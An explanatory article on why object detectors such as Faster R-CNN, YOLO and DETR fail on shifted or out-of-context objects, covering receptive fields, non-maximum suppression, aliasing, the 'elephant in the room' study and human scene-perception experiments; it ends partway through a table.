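# Why object detectors fail where human vision does not

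## How does an object detector turn pixels into labelled boxes?

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and outputs a rectangular box, a label such as "dog" and a confidence score for each one. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems depend on detectors to identify what is in front of the camera. Detectors usually work well, but they can miss or mislabel an object that a person would spot at once. This can happen when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, when an object appears in an unlikely place, such as an elephant in a living room, or when someone alters the object itself, such as by swapping its texture. One proposed explanation is that a detector runs an image through its layers only once, while a person grasps the whole scene quickly and can look again at anything odd.

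### From pixels to a feature map

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The first part of a detector, the backbone, turns these numbers into features. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes the usual training method, in which developers first train the backbone to classify whole images from a large collection such as ImageNet, then train the complete detector on a smaller set of images with boxes drawn on them.

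*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, an old but easy-to-follow network that early detectors used as a backbone. Its main operation is convolution. A filter, a block of weights covering 3×3 pixels, slides across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds the results. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge. The network then replaces any negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody designs these patterns by hand.

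The first layer's 64 filters produce 64 grids of numbers, stacked into a feature map in which each position describes one small region of the image. The second layer applies its own 3×3 filters to that map, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those combinations. After every two or three layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block of each grid, which halves the map's width and height. Five pooling steps shrink a 224×224 image to a 7×7 map, while the stack grows from 64 numbers per position to 512, so the final map locates things less precisely but describes them in more detail.

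All of this is feedforward, meaning that information passes in one direction only, from input to output. Layer ten takes what layer nine produced, and nothing that layer ten computes can send layer nine back to try again. (The brain also has connections that run backwards.)

### How much of the image one unit depends on

Each number in a feature map is the output of one unit, and the area of the image that can influence it is the unit's receptive field. With 3×3 filters, a first-layer unit has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A second-layer unit takes input from 3×3 first-layer units whose patches overlap, so its receptive field is 5×5 pixels, and a third-layer unit's is 7×7. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred three layers of 3×3 filters to one layer of 7×7 filters because, with C input and output channels per layer, the three layers need 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C².

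Pooling makes the field grow much faster. After one pooling step, neighbouring units sit two pixels apart in the original image, so each further 3×3 layer widens the field by four pixels instead of two. After four pooling steps, each layer adds 32. By the last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, the field is 196 pixels wide. For a unit in the middle of a 224×224 image, that covers about three quarters of the image's area. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) adds one more 3×3 layer and reports a field of 228 pixels, which matches this arithmetic.

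So the numbers that end up labelling a cup also carry traces of the table, the hand and the wall behind, though not equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. The number of paths through the network helps explain why. In the three-layer example, 49 paths lead from the central pixel to the unit, but only one leads from each corner pixel. The surroundings still have some influence, and nothing in the architecture marks which pixels belong to the cup.

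### From feature map to boxes

The remaining steps are easiest to see in Faster R-CNN, a detector Ren and colleagues built. It first rescales the photograph so that the shorter side is 600 pixels. A 1000×600 image yields a feature map of roughly 60×40 positions. At each position, a small add-on network evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. That makes about 20,000 anchors for the whole image.

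For every anchor the add-on outputs a score for "object" against "background" and four numbers that correct the anchor's position and size. Two of them shift the centre, as a fraction of the anchor's width or height:

x = xₐ + tₓ·wₐ

The other two stretch the box on a logarithmic scale:

w = wₐ·exp(t_w)

Here x and w are the centre and width of the predicted box, xₐ and wₐ are those of the anchor, and tₓ and t_w are the network's outputs. Height and vertical position work the same way. For an anchor 128 pixels wide and centred at pixel 300, outputs of tₓ = 0.25 and t_w = 0.69 move the centre to pixel 332 and double the width to about 256.

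One object usually activates many anchors, so the detector needs a way to tell when two boxes cover the same thing. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Two 10×10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 5, share 5×10 = 50 units of area. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so their IoU is only 50/150, or about 0.33, even though each box covers half of the other.

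Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that are left. Suppose two boxes have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and an IoU of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the second box. If the boxes belonged to two people standing close together, the output now misses one of them. Faster R-CNN applies NMS with a threshold of 0.7 to its candidate regions, which leaves about 2,000, and in testing it passes the 300 highest-scoring regions to the next stage.

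A second stage takes the piece of the feature map under each surviving region, computes a score for every class, and corrects the box again. Ren and colleagues compare the first stage to attention because it determines "where to look". Both stages use the same feature map, so the second gets no finer detail than the first and cannot recover an object that the backbone lost when computing that map.

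### Other kinds of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. One-stage detectors skip the candidate regions and predict classes and boxes directly at every position of the map. SSD, as described in *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), does this on six feature maps of different resolutions, so that fine maps can catch small objects and coarse maps large ones. It then drops low-scoring boxes and runs NMS. The YOLO family, the most widely used real-time detectors in industry, mostly ran NMS too until recently. The newest version has two output modules (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). The default module learns to produce a single box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image, and needs no NMS. The optional module still uses NMS and is usually slightly more accurate.

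DETR, short for detection transformer, dropped both anchors and NMS. For each region of the image, a transformer's attention layer computes a weight for every other region and uses those weights to mix in their features. One such layer can connect opposite corners of an image, while small filters need many layers to do the same. DETR then uses a fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, each of which gathers information from the image and outputs either one box and label or "nothing here". Training matches each real object to exactly one query and penalizes duplicates, so the network learns not to produce them.

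Comparing every pair of patches takes a lot of computation. A 640×640 image cut into 16-pixel patches has 1,600 patches and about 2.6 million pairs. RT-DETR brought DETR up to real-time speed with a design that needs less computation. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) alternates layers in which a patch attends only to its neighbours with layers in which it attends to the whole image. The backbone in *GTR* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces all-pairs attention with a sweep across the patches that carries a running summary along, moving left to right in one layer, right to left in another, then down and up. Feng, Liu and colleagues call this recurrence, but the sweep happens inside a layer and no later layer sends anything back to an earlier one, so the model is feedforward in the sense that matters here.

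These detectors normally recognize a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector, such as Grounding DINO or OWLv2, takes the name of an object as text and searches the image for whatever matches it. Vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also accept images, can write the coordinates of a box as part of an answer. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared five small VLMs with six detectors. On ordinary COCO photographs of one person, the VLMs placed the box correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time, about as often as the detectors. But the VLMs' boxes come without a confidence score, so a system that receives them can't tell from the output alone which are wrong. A VLM runs its language part again for each piece of text it writes, but it normally encodes the image only once.

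| Kind of detector | Uses NMS? | Does every region attend to every other? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (Faster R-CNN) | Yes | No |
| One-stage (SSD, YOLO) | Yes, though YOLO26 does not by default | Not in the classic convolutional designs |
| Transformer (DETR, RT-DETR, RF-DETR) | No | Yes, in at least some layers |
| Open-vocabulary (Grounding DINO, OWLv2) | Not as a rule | OWLv2 yes; in Grounding DINO each region samples a few chosen points |
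| VLMs that output boxes | No | Usually, in at least some layers |

The right-hand column matters for the one-pass explanation because it separates relating the parts of an image to each other from going through the image more than once. A transformer can relate every part of an image to every other part in a single pass.

### What a COCO score measures

Researchers compare detectors mainly on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes around objects of 80 classes. About 118,000 of the photographs are for training. The score is average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, researchers rank all the detector's boxes for that class by confidence and go down the list, checking each box against the true ones. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages precision over all levels of recall. If there are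 two dogs, and the detector's three "dog" boxes are right, wrong and right, in that order, precision is 1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second. AP is then about 0.83, which papers usually write as 83.

A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is high enough. Under AP50, the IoU must be at least 0.5, so the two half-overlapping boxes above would count as a miss. COCO's main score, mAP, is the average precision averaged over all classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.62 passes three of those thresholds and fails seven, so an mAP of 60 doesn't mean the detector misses 40 percent of objects.

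*DINOv3* (2025) puts a small detector on top of a backbone with seven billion parameters. Its best average precision on COCO is 66.1 when it combines predictions from several resolutions of each image, and 65.6 with a single resolution. The paper calls performance on benchmarks like COCO "mostly saturated". Among detectors fast enough for live video, the largest model from Robinson and colleagues was the first to pass 60. Feng and colleagues' detector reaches 59.4, against 56.9 for the largest YOLO26 in their comparison. Its AP50 is 77.3, and its average precision ranges from 42.1 on small objects to 76.4 on large ones.

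High scores like these are weak evidence of how a detector will handle unusual images, partly because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. Robinson and colleagues argue that recent specialist detectors have in effect overfitted to COCO, through architectures and training schedules tuned to it. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this kind of problem with pictures of the same 80 classes in bad weather and as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handicrafts. A standard Faster R-CNN scored 37.4 mAP on COCO, 16.4 on the new pictures overall and 9.8 on the sketches. DETR beat it by 4.6 points on COCO but by only 0.7 on the new pictures. Changing the backbone helped far more than changing the parts that draw the boxes, which fits with every later stage depending on the one feature map the backbone produces.

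That gap has since closed for the best detectors. *DINOv3* reports 66.4 on COCO-O, slightly above its score on COCO itself. But images can be unusual in ways other than style, and COCO-O contains no deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues reduced a Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 80.4 to 0.1 on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, by changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

Failures caused by odd surroundings are even harder to see in an average score. COCO's photographs mostly show things in their usual places, such as cups on tables and elephants outdoors. If 20 of 5,000 test images showed an elephant indoors, a detector could miss every one of those elephants and its overall score would hardly change, because elephants are only one of 80 classes.

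## What goes wrong when an elephant is pasted into a living room?

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, made the kind of picture that COCO lacks. They took a COCO photograph of a living room in which a man is playing a video game. They cut an elephant out of another photograph, following the outline that comes with COCO's annotations, and pasted it into the room. Then they ran a detector on the result, moved the elephant and ran the detector again. Three things went wrong:

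- The detector found the elephant at some positions and missed it completely at others, and its confidence jumped up and down in between.
- The elephant's label depended on where it stood. At one position the detector called it a chair.
- Objects that the elephant did not touch changed too. A cup and a row of books disappeared from the output, and a chair became a couch.

An elephant in a living room is a contrived example, so the researchers also made test images at random. They picked two COCO photographs, cut a random object out of one and slid it across the other in 10-pixel steps, which gave about a thousand images per pair. They tested five detectors trained on COCO: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of Mask R-CNN (a related detector that also traces each object's outline) and one SSD. Their COCO scores ranged from 21 to 43 mAP, and the detector that had failed on the elephant scored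 highest.

The detector also failed on the random pictures. When the researchers slid a keyboard across a photograph of hot dogs, it labelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, it detected a couch below the table and labelled another hot dog as a teddy bear. In a side test, the researchers uploaded a few pictures to Google's image-analysis service, which also reads text. The service read the same sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and "La Cop" with it in another, though the keyboard was far from the sign both times.

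The published examples are not typical. The researchers sorted the results by how many new classes appeared in the output, which puts the strangest pictures first.

### How often the other objects change

To find out how common the effect is, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they compared the detector's boxes with its boxes for the original photograph. They paired up boxes of the same class so that the total IoU was as large as possible, and computed a matching score:

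S = (sum of the paired IoUs) / max(N_new − 1, N_old)

N_old is the number of boxes in the original photograph and N_new the number after pasting. Subtracting 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. Suppose the detector originally finds a person, a television, a cup and a chair. After the elephant is pasted in, it finds the first three again, with IoUs of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, but labels the chair a couch and also detects the elephant. The score is 2.7 / max(5 − 1, 4), or about 0.68. A position counts as disturbed if its score is below a chosen threshold, so this one is disturbed at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

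The table gives the percentage of positions that were disturbed.

| Which positions and matches count | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring labels | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

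The meaning of the threshold is somewhat unclear. The main text applies it to S, as above, but the caption defines it as the lowest IoU at which two boxes count as a match. Under the caption's definition, a position counts as disturbed if the detector loses even one chair.

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6 percent of positions, but at 4.5 percent when it covered none of them. Some of the changes in the top row aren't mistakes, because even a perfect detector would stop reporting a cup if the elephant completely hid it.

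The figures at 0.99 look much worse, 75.6 and 22.4 percent, but that threshold is extremely strict. If a 100-by-100-pixel box moves sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the old box is 9,900 / 10,100, or 0.98, which is below the threshold. Many of these disturbances may be shifts of a pixel or two.

The dramatic pictures show a real but fairly rare effect. When the pasted object covered nothing, the other detections remained stable at more than 95 percent of positions by the 0.5 standard. A search through a thousand such positions would still find about 45 where other detections were disturbed, enough to supply many striking pictures.

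The score in the table also doesn't change if the detector misses the pasted object, here the elephant, so the study gives no rate for how often the detector misses or mislabels it. The study also doesn't identify the detector that produced the numbers.

### The cat labelled "zebra"

Rosenfeld and colleagues' main explanation is feature interference, meaning that pixels which do not belong to an object affect how the detector labels it. They demonstrated it on a picture of a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra:

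1. They blanked every pixel outside the cat's box. The label was still "zebra", so the detector did not need the rest of the picture to make this mistake.
2. They also blanked the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. The label changed to "cat", so those pixels had caused the mistake.
3. They filled the area outside the box with random noise. The label changed to "dog", although the cat's own pixels were the same as before.

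Both kinds of interference follow from how detectors work. A cat doesn't fill its rectangular box, so the box always contains some pixels of something else. Receptive fields also extend beyond the box. In this case, the label depended on a single position in the feature map.

Step 2 is good evidence, though it comes from one picture and one detector. Step 3 is weaker because random noise looks nothing like a real room, and because blanking the real surroundings in step 1 had not changed the label. The test shows that pixels outside the box can change a label, but not that ordinary surroundings often do.

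### Covered objects, cut-out edges and unfamiliar pairs

Rosenfeld and colleagues believe that feature interference is "perhaps the root cause" of most of what they saw, but they list several other possible causes.

One explanation is that the pasted object partly covers others. This probably accounts for most of the stronger disturbances, since the rate at 0.5 in the table drops from 20.6 to 4.5 percent when nothing is covered, but it cannot explain the remaining 4.5 percent.

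Another possible cause is the cut-out's edge. Pasting leaves a sharp outline that real photographs don't have, and the 2018 study did not try softening it. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) did, in a related experiment that moved objects onto new backgrounds. It compared raw cut-and-paste with four increasingly heavy kinds of blending, which trimmed the outline, softened it and then matched the object's brightness to the background. Each version covered 32,370 object-background pairs. Detectors missed more objects on unlikely backgrounds in every version, so sharp edges are probably not the main reason that detectors miss a pasted object. The experiment did not test whether edges affect the detection of other objects far away.

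A third possibility is that the detector has learned which objects belong together, and an elephant among books breaks the pattern. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by copying an object to another place in the same photograph, which introduced no new pairing of classes. Errors still appeared, though some of them do look like effects of context. A cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and the bottom of a partly covered plant near a person's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup.

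*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using realistic generated scenes in which no two of the objects ever appear together in COCO's training images. The scenes have no cut-out edges, and the researchers instructed the generator to make every object fully visible. Co-DINO, a DETR-style detector trained on COCO, had an average precision of 88.2 on scenes with usual combinations and 83.3 on the never-seen ones. Grounding DINO, which trained on far more varied data, scored 93.3 and 92.4. Unfamiliar combinations therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, but on their own they rarely cause a detector to miss a clearly visible object.

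### Can NMS pass a disturbance along?

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that NMS could spread a disturbance across the image. For example, three overlapping boxes along a row of chairs might have scores of 0.9 (A), 0.8 (B) and 0.7 (C). B overlaps heavily with both A and C, but A and C don't overlap enough for NMS to delete either because of the other. NMS keeps A, deletes B because of A, and keeps C. If an elephant is pasted over A and the detector no longer finds it, NMS keeps B and deletes C because of B, so the detector loses a chair that the elephant doesn't touch.

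A chain reaction in non-maximum suppression (NMS) could make a detector lose an object far from the elephant, but only if an unbroken chain of overlapping boxes connects the two. A cup on its own across the room has no such chain. NMS also works on scores that the network has already computed, so it can't explain why a distant object's score changes. The researchers didn't measure how often chain reactions occur, and all five of their detectors use NMS, so their results can't show what would happen without it.

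### Why one pixel can matter

The last cause on the list has to do with how networks shrink their feature maps. Many layers keep only every second position. Take a row of pixels with very fine stripes:

0 1 0 1 0 1

When a row of black and white stripes has the values 0 1 0 1 0 1, a layer that keeps the first, third and fifth values outputs 0 0 0. If the stripes shift by one pixel, the row becomes 1 0 1 0 1 0 and the same layer outputs 1 1 1. The layer's output changes from all black to all white, even though the picture has hardly changed.

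This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one because the samples are too far apart. A repeating pattern needs at least two samples per repeat. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel leaves only one sample per repeat.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested how small shifts in position affect networks that classify whole images. They shrank 1,000 photographs, placed each on a black background and moved it by one pixel. For some networks, the top label changed almost 30 percent of the time. Labels changed less often when they shifted an ordinary crop of the photograph instead. In one version of ResNet50, a common backbone, the rate was 14 percent rather than 29.

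A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 percent of the time. The networks had learned to ignore small shifts only in the kind of picture they were trained on, which does not include a living room with an elephant in it.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling, and Zhang (2019) built this into common networks in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. If the striped row continues on both sides, every pixel becomes 0.5, so the layer gets 0.5 0.5 0.5 regardless of where the stripes start. The blur removes the stripes without creating a false pattern.

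Max pooling needs an extra blurring step to make its output less sensitive to small shifts. In Zhang's example, ordinary pooling takes the larger value in each pair of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and produces 0 1 0 1. After a one-pixel shift, it produces 1 1 1 1. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then drops every second value. Its outputs before and after the shift are much closer, at 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. In ResNet50, the strongest blur increased how often the network gave the same answer across shifts by 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

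Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on their shrunken photographs and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time. After blurring, networks set low values to zero, which can bring sharp detail back. In their example, two shifted copies of a signal become 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0 after blurring and sampling. Both add up to 8. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

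Other researchers have changed the sampling itself. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a layer that chooses which positions to keep based on their content. With the striped row, it would keep the 1s whichever way the row shifted. This makes a classifier completely stable under whole-pixel shifts, but *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that it fails for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found another source of aliasing in one of the layers that networks use to keep their numbers in a steady range.

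Detectors are also sensitive to small shifts. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each COCO test image on a black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They then scored each detector twice, once using the best position for every image and once using the worst. The gap in AP50 was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These are gaps between extremes, so an average one-pixel shift does less harm. In one picture, a detector labelled the same animal an elephant before the shift and a cow after it. Adding Zhang's blur to RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN shrank their gaps by about 30 percent. CenterNet was the least stable but doesn't use ordinary NMS, so NMS can't be the main source of this problem.

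Shift sensitivity plausibly explains why the elephant flickers in and out of the output as it moves. It doesn't explain the missing books well, because they stayed on the same pixels throughout. Only the elephant moved, so it must have affected the features or boxes that represent the books, for example through interference or an NMS chain.

### Do newer detectors still do this?

Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the elephant experiment on detectors from 2025 or 2026. In the closest test, Zlotnikov and colleagues moved a single object within its own photograph and filled the hole with matching background. They used 1,355 images in which the object could move without overlapping another.

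| Detector | Change in how often it missed the moved object |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% |
| D-FINE | +20.7% |
| RF-DETR | +12.0% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% |
| YOLO26 | −0.2% |

These changes are relative to each detector's number of misses, so +12 percent means 112 misses where there had been 100. Faster R-CNN, the kind of detector that failed on the elephant, did worst, and YOLO26 was practically unaffected. Across all objects in the image, including the moved one, misses rose by only 2 to 8 percent, so large effects on the other objects are unlikely. This is an easier test than the elephant, though, because the moved object stays in a scene where it belongs.

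Position can matter much more when the object is strange. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to paint random objects onto roads, making 2,000 versions of each chosen street scene. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular parts of the road even when every object was a robot, so the kind of object did not cause the clusters. Their location varied with the scene, the detector and the wording of the text prompt. Perspective may partly explain this, since the painted areas were all the same size and an object far down the road should look smaller.

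Recent evidence on distant effects is thin and mixed. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports that when researchers erased one seal from a photograph, YOLOv9 sometimes became more confident about another seal nearby. *MObI* (2025), by contrast, reports that when researchers realistically reinserted 372 road objects into driving scenes, one per scene, the detector's boxes for the untouched objects stayed almost identical. That detector also used laser distance measurements, which may have made it steadier.

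### The missing second look

Tsotsos, who co-wrote the 2018 study, thinks the underlying problem is that detectors cannot look again. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, he says that at the top of a network "you have everything connected to everything", so any feature can interfere with any output. The article compares detectors with a person who glimpses a circle and a square, one red and the other blue, and then has to name the square's colour. The person may mix up the colours, but will often notice the confusion, ask for another look and attend only to the square.

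Tsotsos's theory of vision, selective tuning, proposes a mechanism for this. After a first pass, a signal travels back down through the layers and weakens the signals from everything around the object of interest, so the next pass gets a cleaner version of the object.

The 2018 study did not test this hypothesis. Rosenfeld and colleagues left building such a detector for future work. They also did not test people, and relied on earlier research for the claim that humans recognize objects out of context, though more slowly.

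The cat result gives the idea some support, because the same one-pass network labelled the cat correctly once the researchers blanked the pixels in the box that weren't part of it. But the researchers already knew the cat's outline. A detector taking a second look would have to work out which pixels to ignore from a first pass that had labelled the cat a zebra.

There is also evidence that a detector doesn't always need a second look at an image. Gairola and colleagues retrained Co-DINO with extra objects pasted into its training images, and its score on the unseen combinations rose from 83.3 to 90.4, even though it still processes each image only once.

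## How much does recognition depend on the surrounding scene?

A small grey shape beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, while the same shape on a forest path is more likely a stone. People and detectors both use the surroundings this way. It usually helps, but it causes mistakes when an object appears where it doesn't belong, like the elephant in the living room, or when an object usually found in a scene is missing.

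### Why the best guess can be wrong

Bayes' rule combines two kinds of evidence: how well the pixels fit each possible object, and how common each object is in that kind of scene. In terms of odds:

final odds = odds from the pixels × odds from the scene

Suppose the pixels in a box fit an elephant 20 times better than a chair, but living rooms contain 1,000 chairs for every elephant. The odds of elephant to chair are then 20 × 1/1,000, or 1 to 50, so the best guess is still "chair".

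A detector can mistake an elephant in a living room for a chair even when the pixels fit an elephant better, because chairs are far more common there. Suppose a set of living-room images contains 5,000 chairs and 5 elephants, and a certain pattern of pixels appears in 1 percent of the chairs and 20 percent of the elephants. The pattern then appears in 50 chairs and one elephant, so a detector that always labels it "chair" is right in 50 of 51 cases and wrong about that elephant.

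A clear view of an object can outweigh an unlikely setting. If the scene makes a chair 1,000 times more likely than an elephant, but the pixels fit an elephant 100,000 times better, Bayes' rule favors the elephant by 100 to 1. A large, sharp, fully visible elephant ought to supply evidence that strong, so the unlikely setting doesn't justify missing it. The scene should matter most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

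The odds a detector infers from the scene can also be wrong. It learns them from its training photographs, and if none of those shows an elephant in a living room, it can't learn whether the odds against one are a thousand to one or a million to one. An engineer can't correct the odds directly, because the detector's feature map mixes the object with its surroundings and doesn't store the odds as a separate number.

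### What people miss in a glimpse

People also do worse when an object doesn't fit its scene. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, made line drawings of kitchens, streets and other places in which one object could break up to three of five rules. With a fire hydrant, the violations look like this:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
- Interposition: the building behind it shows through.
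- Probability: it stands in a kitchen.
- Position: it sits on top of a mailbox in the street.
- Size: it is bigger than a building.

Ninety-six students each viewed 247 scenes. Before each scene, the student read the name of an object. The scene then appeared for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to a second spot. A mask of random lines with a dot in it replaced the scene, and the student said whether the named object had been where the dot was. Students missed 24.9 percent of the objects in normal positions and 45.0 percent of those that broke a rule, and they were also slower with the objects that broke a rule.

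Some of those misses could be guesses. A student who hadn't seen the hydrant clearly might answer "no" because hydrants don't belong in kitchens. Researchers usually check for this with d′ ("d prime"), which compares how often people say "yes" when the object is there with how often they say it when the object is not. A d′ of zero means that they can't tell the difference. In this experiment it fell from 1.62 with no violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. So the students were worse at detecting the object, not just more reluctant to say "yes".

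People found a hydrant on a mailbox as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so a single glance was enough for them to register how objects were arranged as well as the kind of place. A rule-breaking object did not make the normal objects around it harder for people to detect. In the elephant study, however, the detector sometimes stopped detecting objects that the elephant didn't touch.

Later experiments replaced the drawings with photographs. Davenport and Potter (2004) used colour pictures with one prominent object, and Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, reported that people perceive objects more accurately in typical settings than in atypical ones. Davenport (2007) separated the effect of the background from that of neighbouring objects. People reported objects from the same setting more accurately than unrelated objects, whether or not the objects fitted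 the background.

Seeing is deliberately difficult in these experiments. They explain why someone might miss a hydrant in a kitchen after a glimpse, but nobody would expect them to miss it after looking for several seconds.

### People and models on the same pictures

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) measured how much the surroundings help people recognize an object, using 2,259 COCO pictures in ten experiments with 80 people each. Participants first saw a box marking where the object would appear, then the picture, which was shown for 200 milliseconds in most experiments. They then typed one word for the object. The correct answers came from other people, who had viewed the whole picture without a time limit.

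When only the object was visible, people named 14 percent of the smallest objects and 67 percent of the largest. Showing the whole picture multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because a large object itself provides plenty of evidence.

Slightly blurring the surroundings didn't reduce people's accuracy, and neither did cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling the ones without the object. Shuffling 16 pieces did. People did worse when objects were pasted into scenes where they didn't belong than when they saw almost no surroundings.

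The researchers gave the same tasks to three models, including an adapted version of the detector YOLOv3. When object size varied, people averaged 58 percent accuracy and YOLOv3 26 percent. When backgrounds were swapped, the averages were 43 and 19 percent. The comparison isn't exact, since people could type any word while the models chose from 55 labels. Still, YOLOv3's main problem was that it was bad at small objects and didn't use the surroundings to identify them the way people did, not that it relied too much on context.

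The researchers also built their own model, CATNet, which came much closer to people, with 48 percent in the first experiment and 44 percent in the second. It receives an enlarged view of the object along with the whole picture, and a recurrent module weighs different parts of both over eight steps. Recurrence, which lets the model look again, accounts for only some of its advantage, because CATNet also gained from the enlarged view and gained a lot from weighting parts of the image.

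People benefited less from an object's surroundings when a patterned mask followed the picture after 50 to 100 milliseconds, but their accuracy on objects shown alone didn't change. Researchers use this technique, called backward masking, to disrupt recurrent processing in the brain, so people may need some of that processing to make full use of a scene. They still need very little time to take the scene in. In another experiment, showing the surroundings for just 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help.

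*When Pigs Fly* (2021) used a simulated home, which avoided the artificial edges of pasted objects and let the researchers make an object float, change its size or put it among things it doesn't belong with. They tested people and models on 36 kinds of object and built a transformer that combines features of the object with features of its surroundings. The transformer reached human-level performance, so neural networks can close the gap with people, at least on these scenes.

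### Asking about the unexpected

Vision-language models can answer a direct question about a picture, such as "Is there a train in the image?" In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) used such questions to test how context affects the models' answers. They took 50 questions about COCO photographs from an existing test, POPE, and changed the object in each question while keeping the photograph and the correct answer the same. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and the correct answer was still yes. For a field with a cow, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?", and the correct answer was still no.

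The scores are macro F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of about 0.69. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so random guessing on a balanced test scores about 50 out of 100. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and around 60 on the new ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop of nearly 40 points, even in a sample of only fifty questions.

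The 40-point drop can't be attributed to context alone, because the new questions also asked about different objects. Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, since the photographs were the same. But a vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller than the bat, and "vehicle" is a vaguer word. A cow also looks much more like a sheep than like a truck, so a model might say "yes" to the sheep because of the cow's appearance rather than the scene. The researchers also chose the new questions by hand.

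Their larger benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 1,000 "yes" questions and 1,000 "no" questions, chosen automatically. For the "yes" questions, the researchers took the smaller half of the labelled objects in each photograph and gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger ones. They kept an object if GPT-5 predicted it would be absent. For the "no" questions, they found a similar photograph and picked absent objects that CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rated as the best fit for it. A check of 300 questions found six errors. The mismatch was only borderline in 65 of the 150 "yes" questions checked, so the test contains fewer clearly out-of-place objects than its purpose suggests.

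| Model | Macro F1 on POPE | Macro F1 on ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 |
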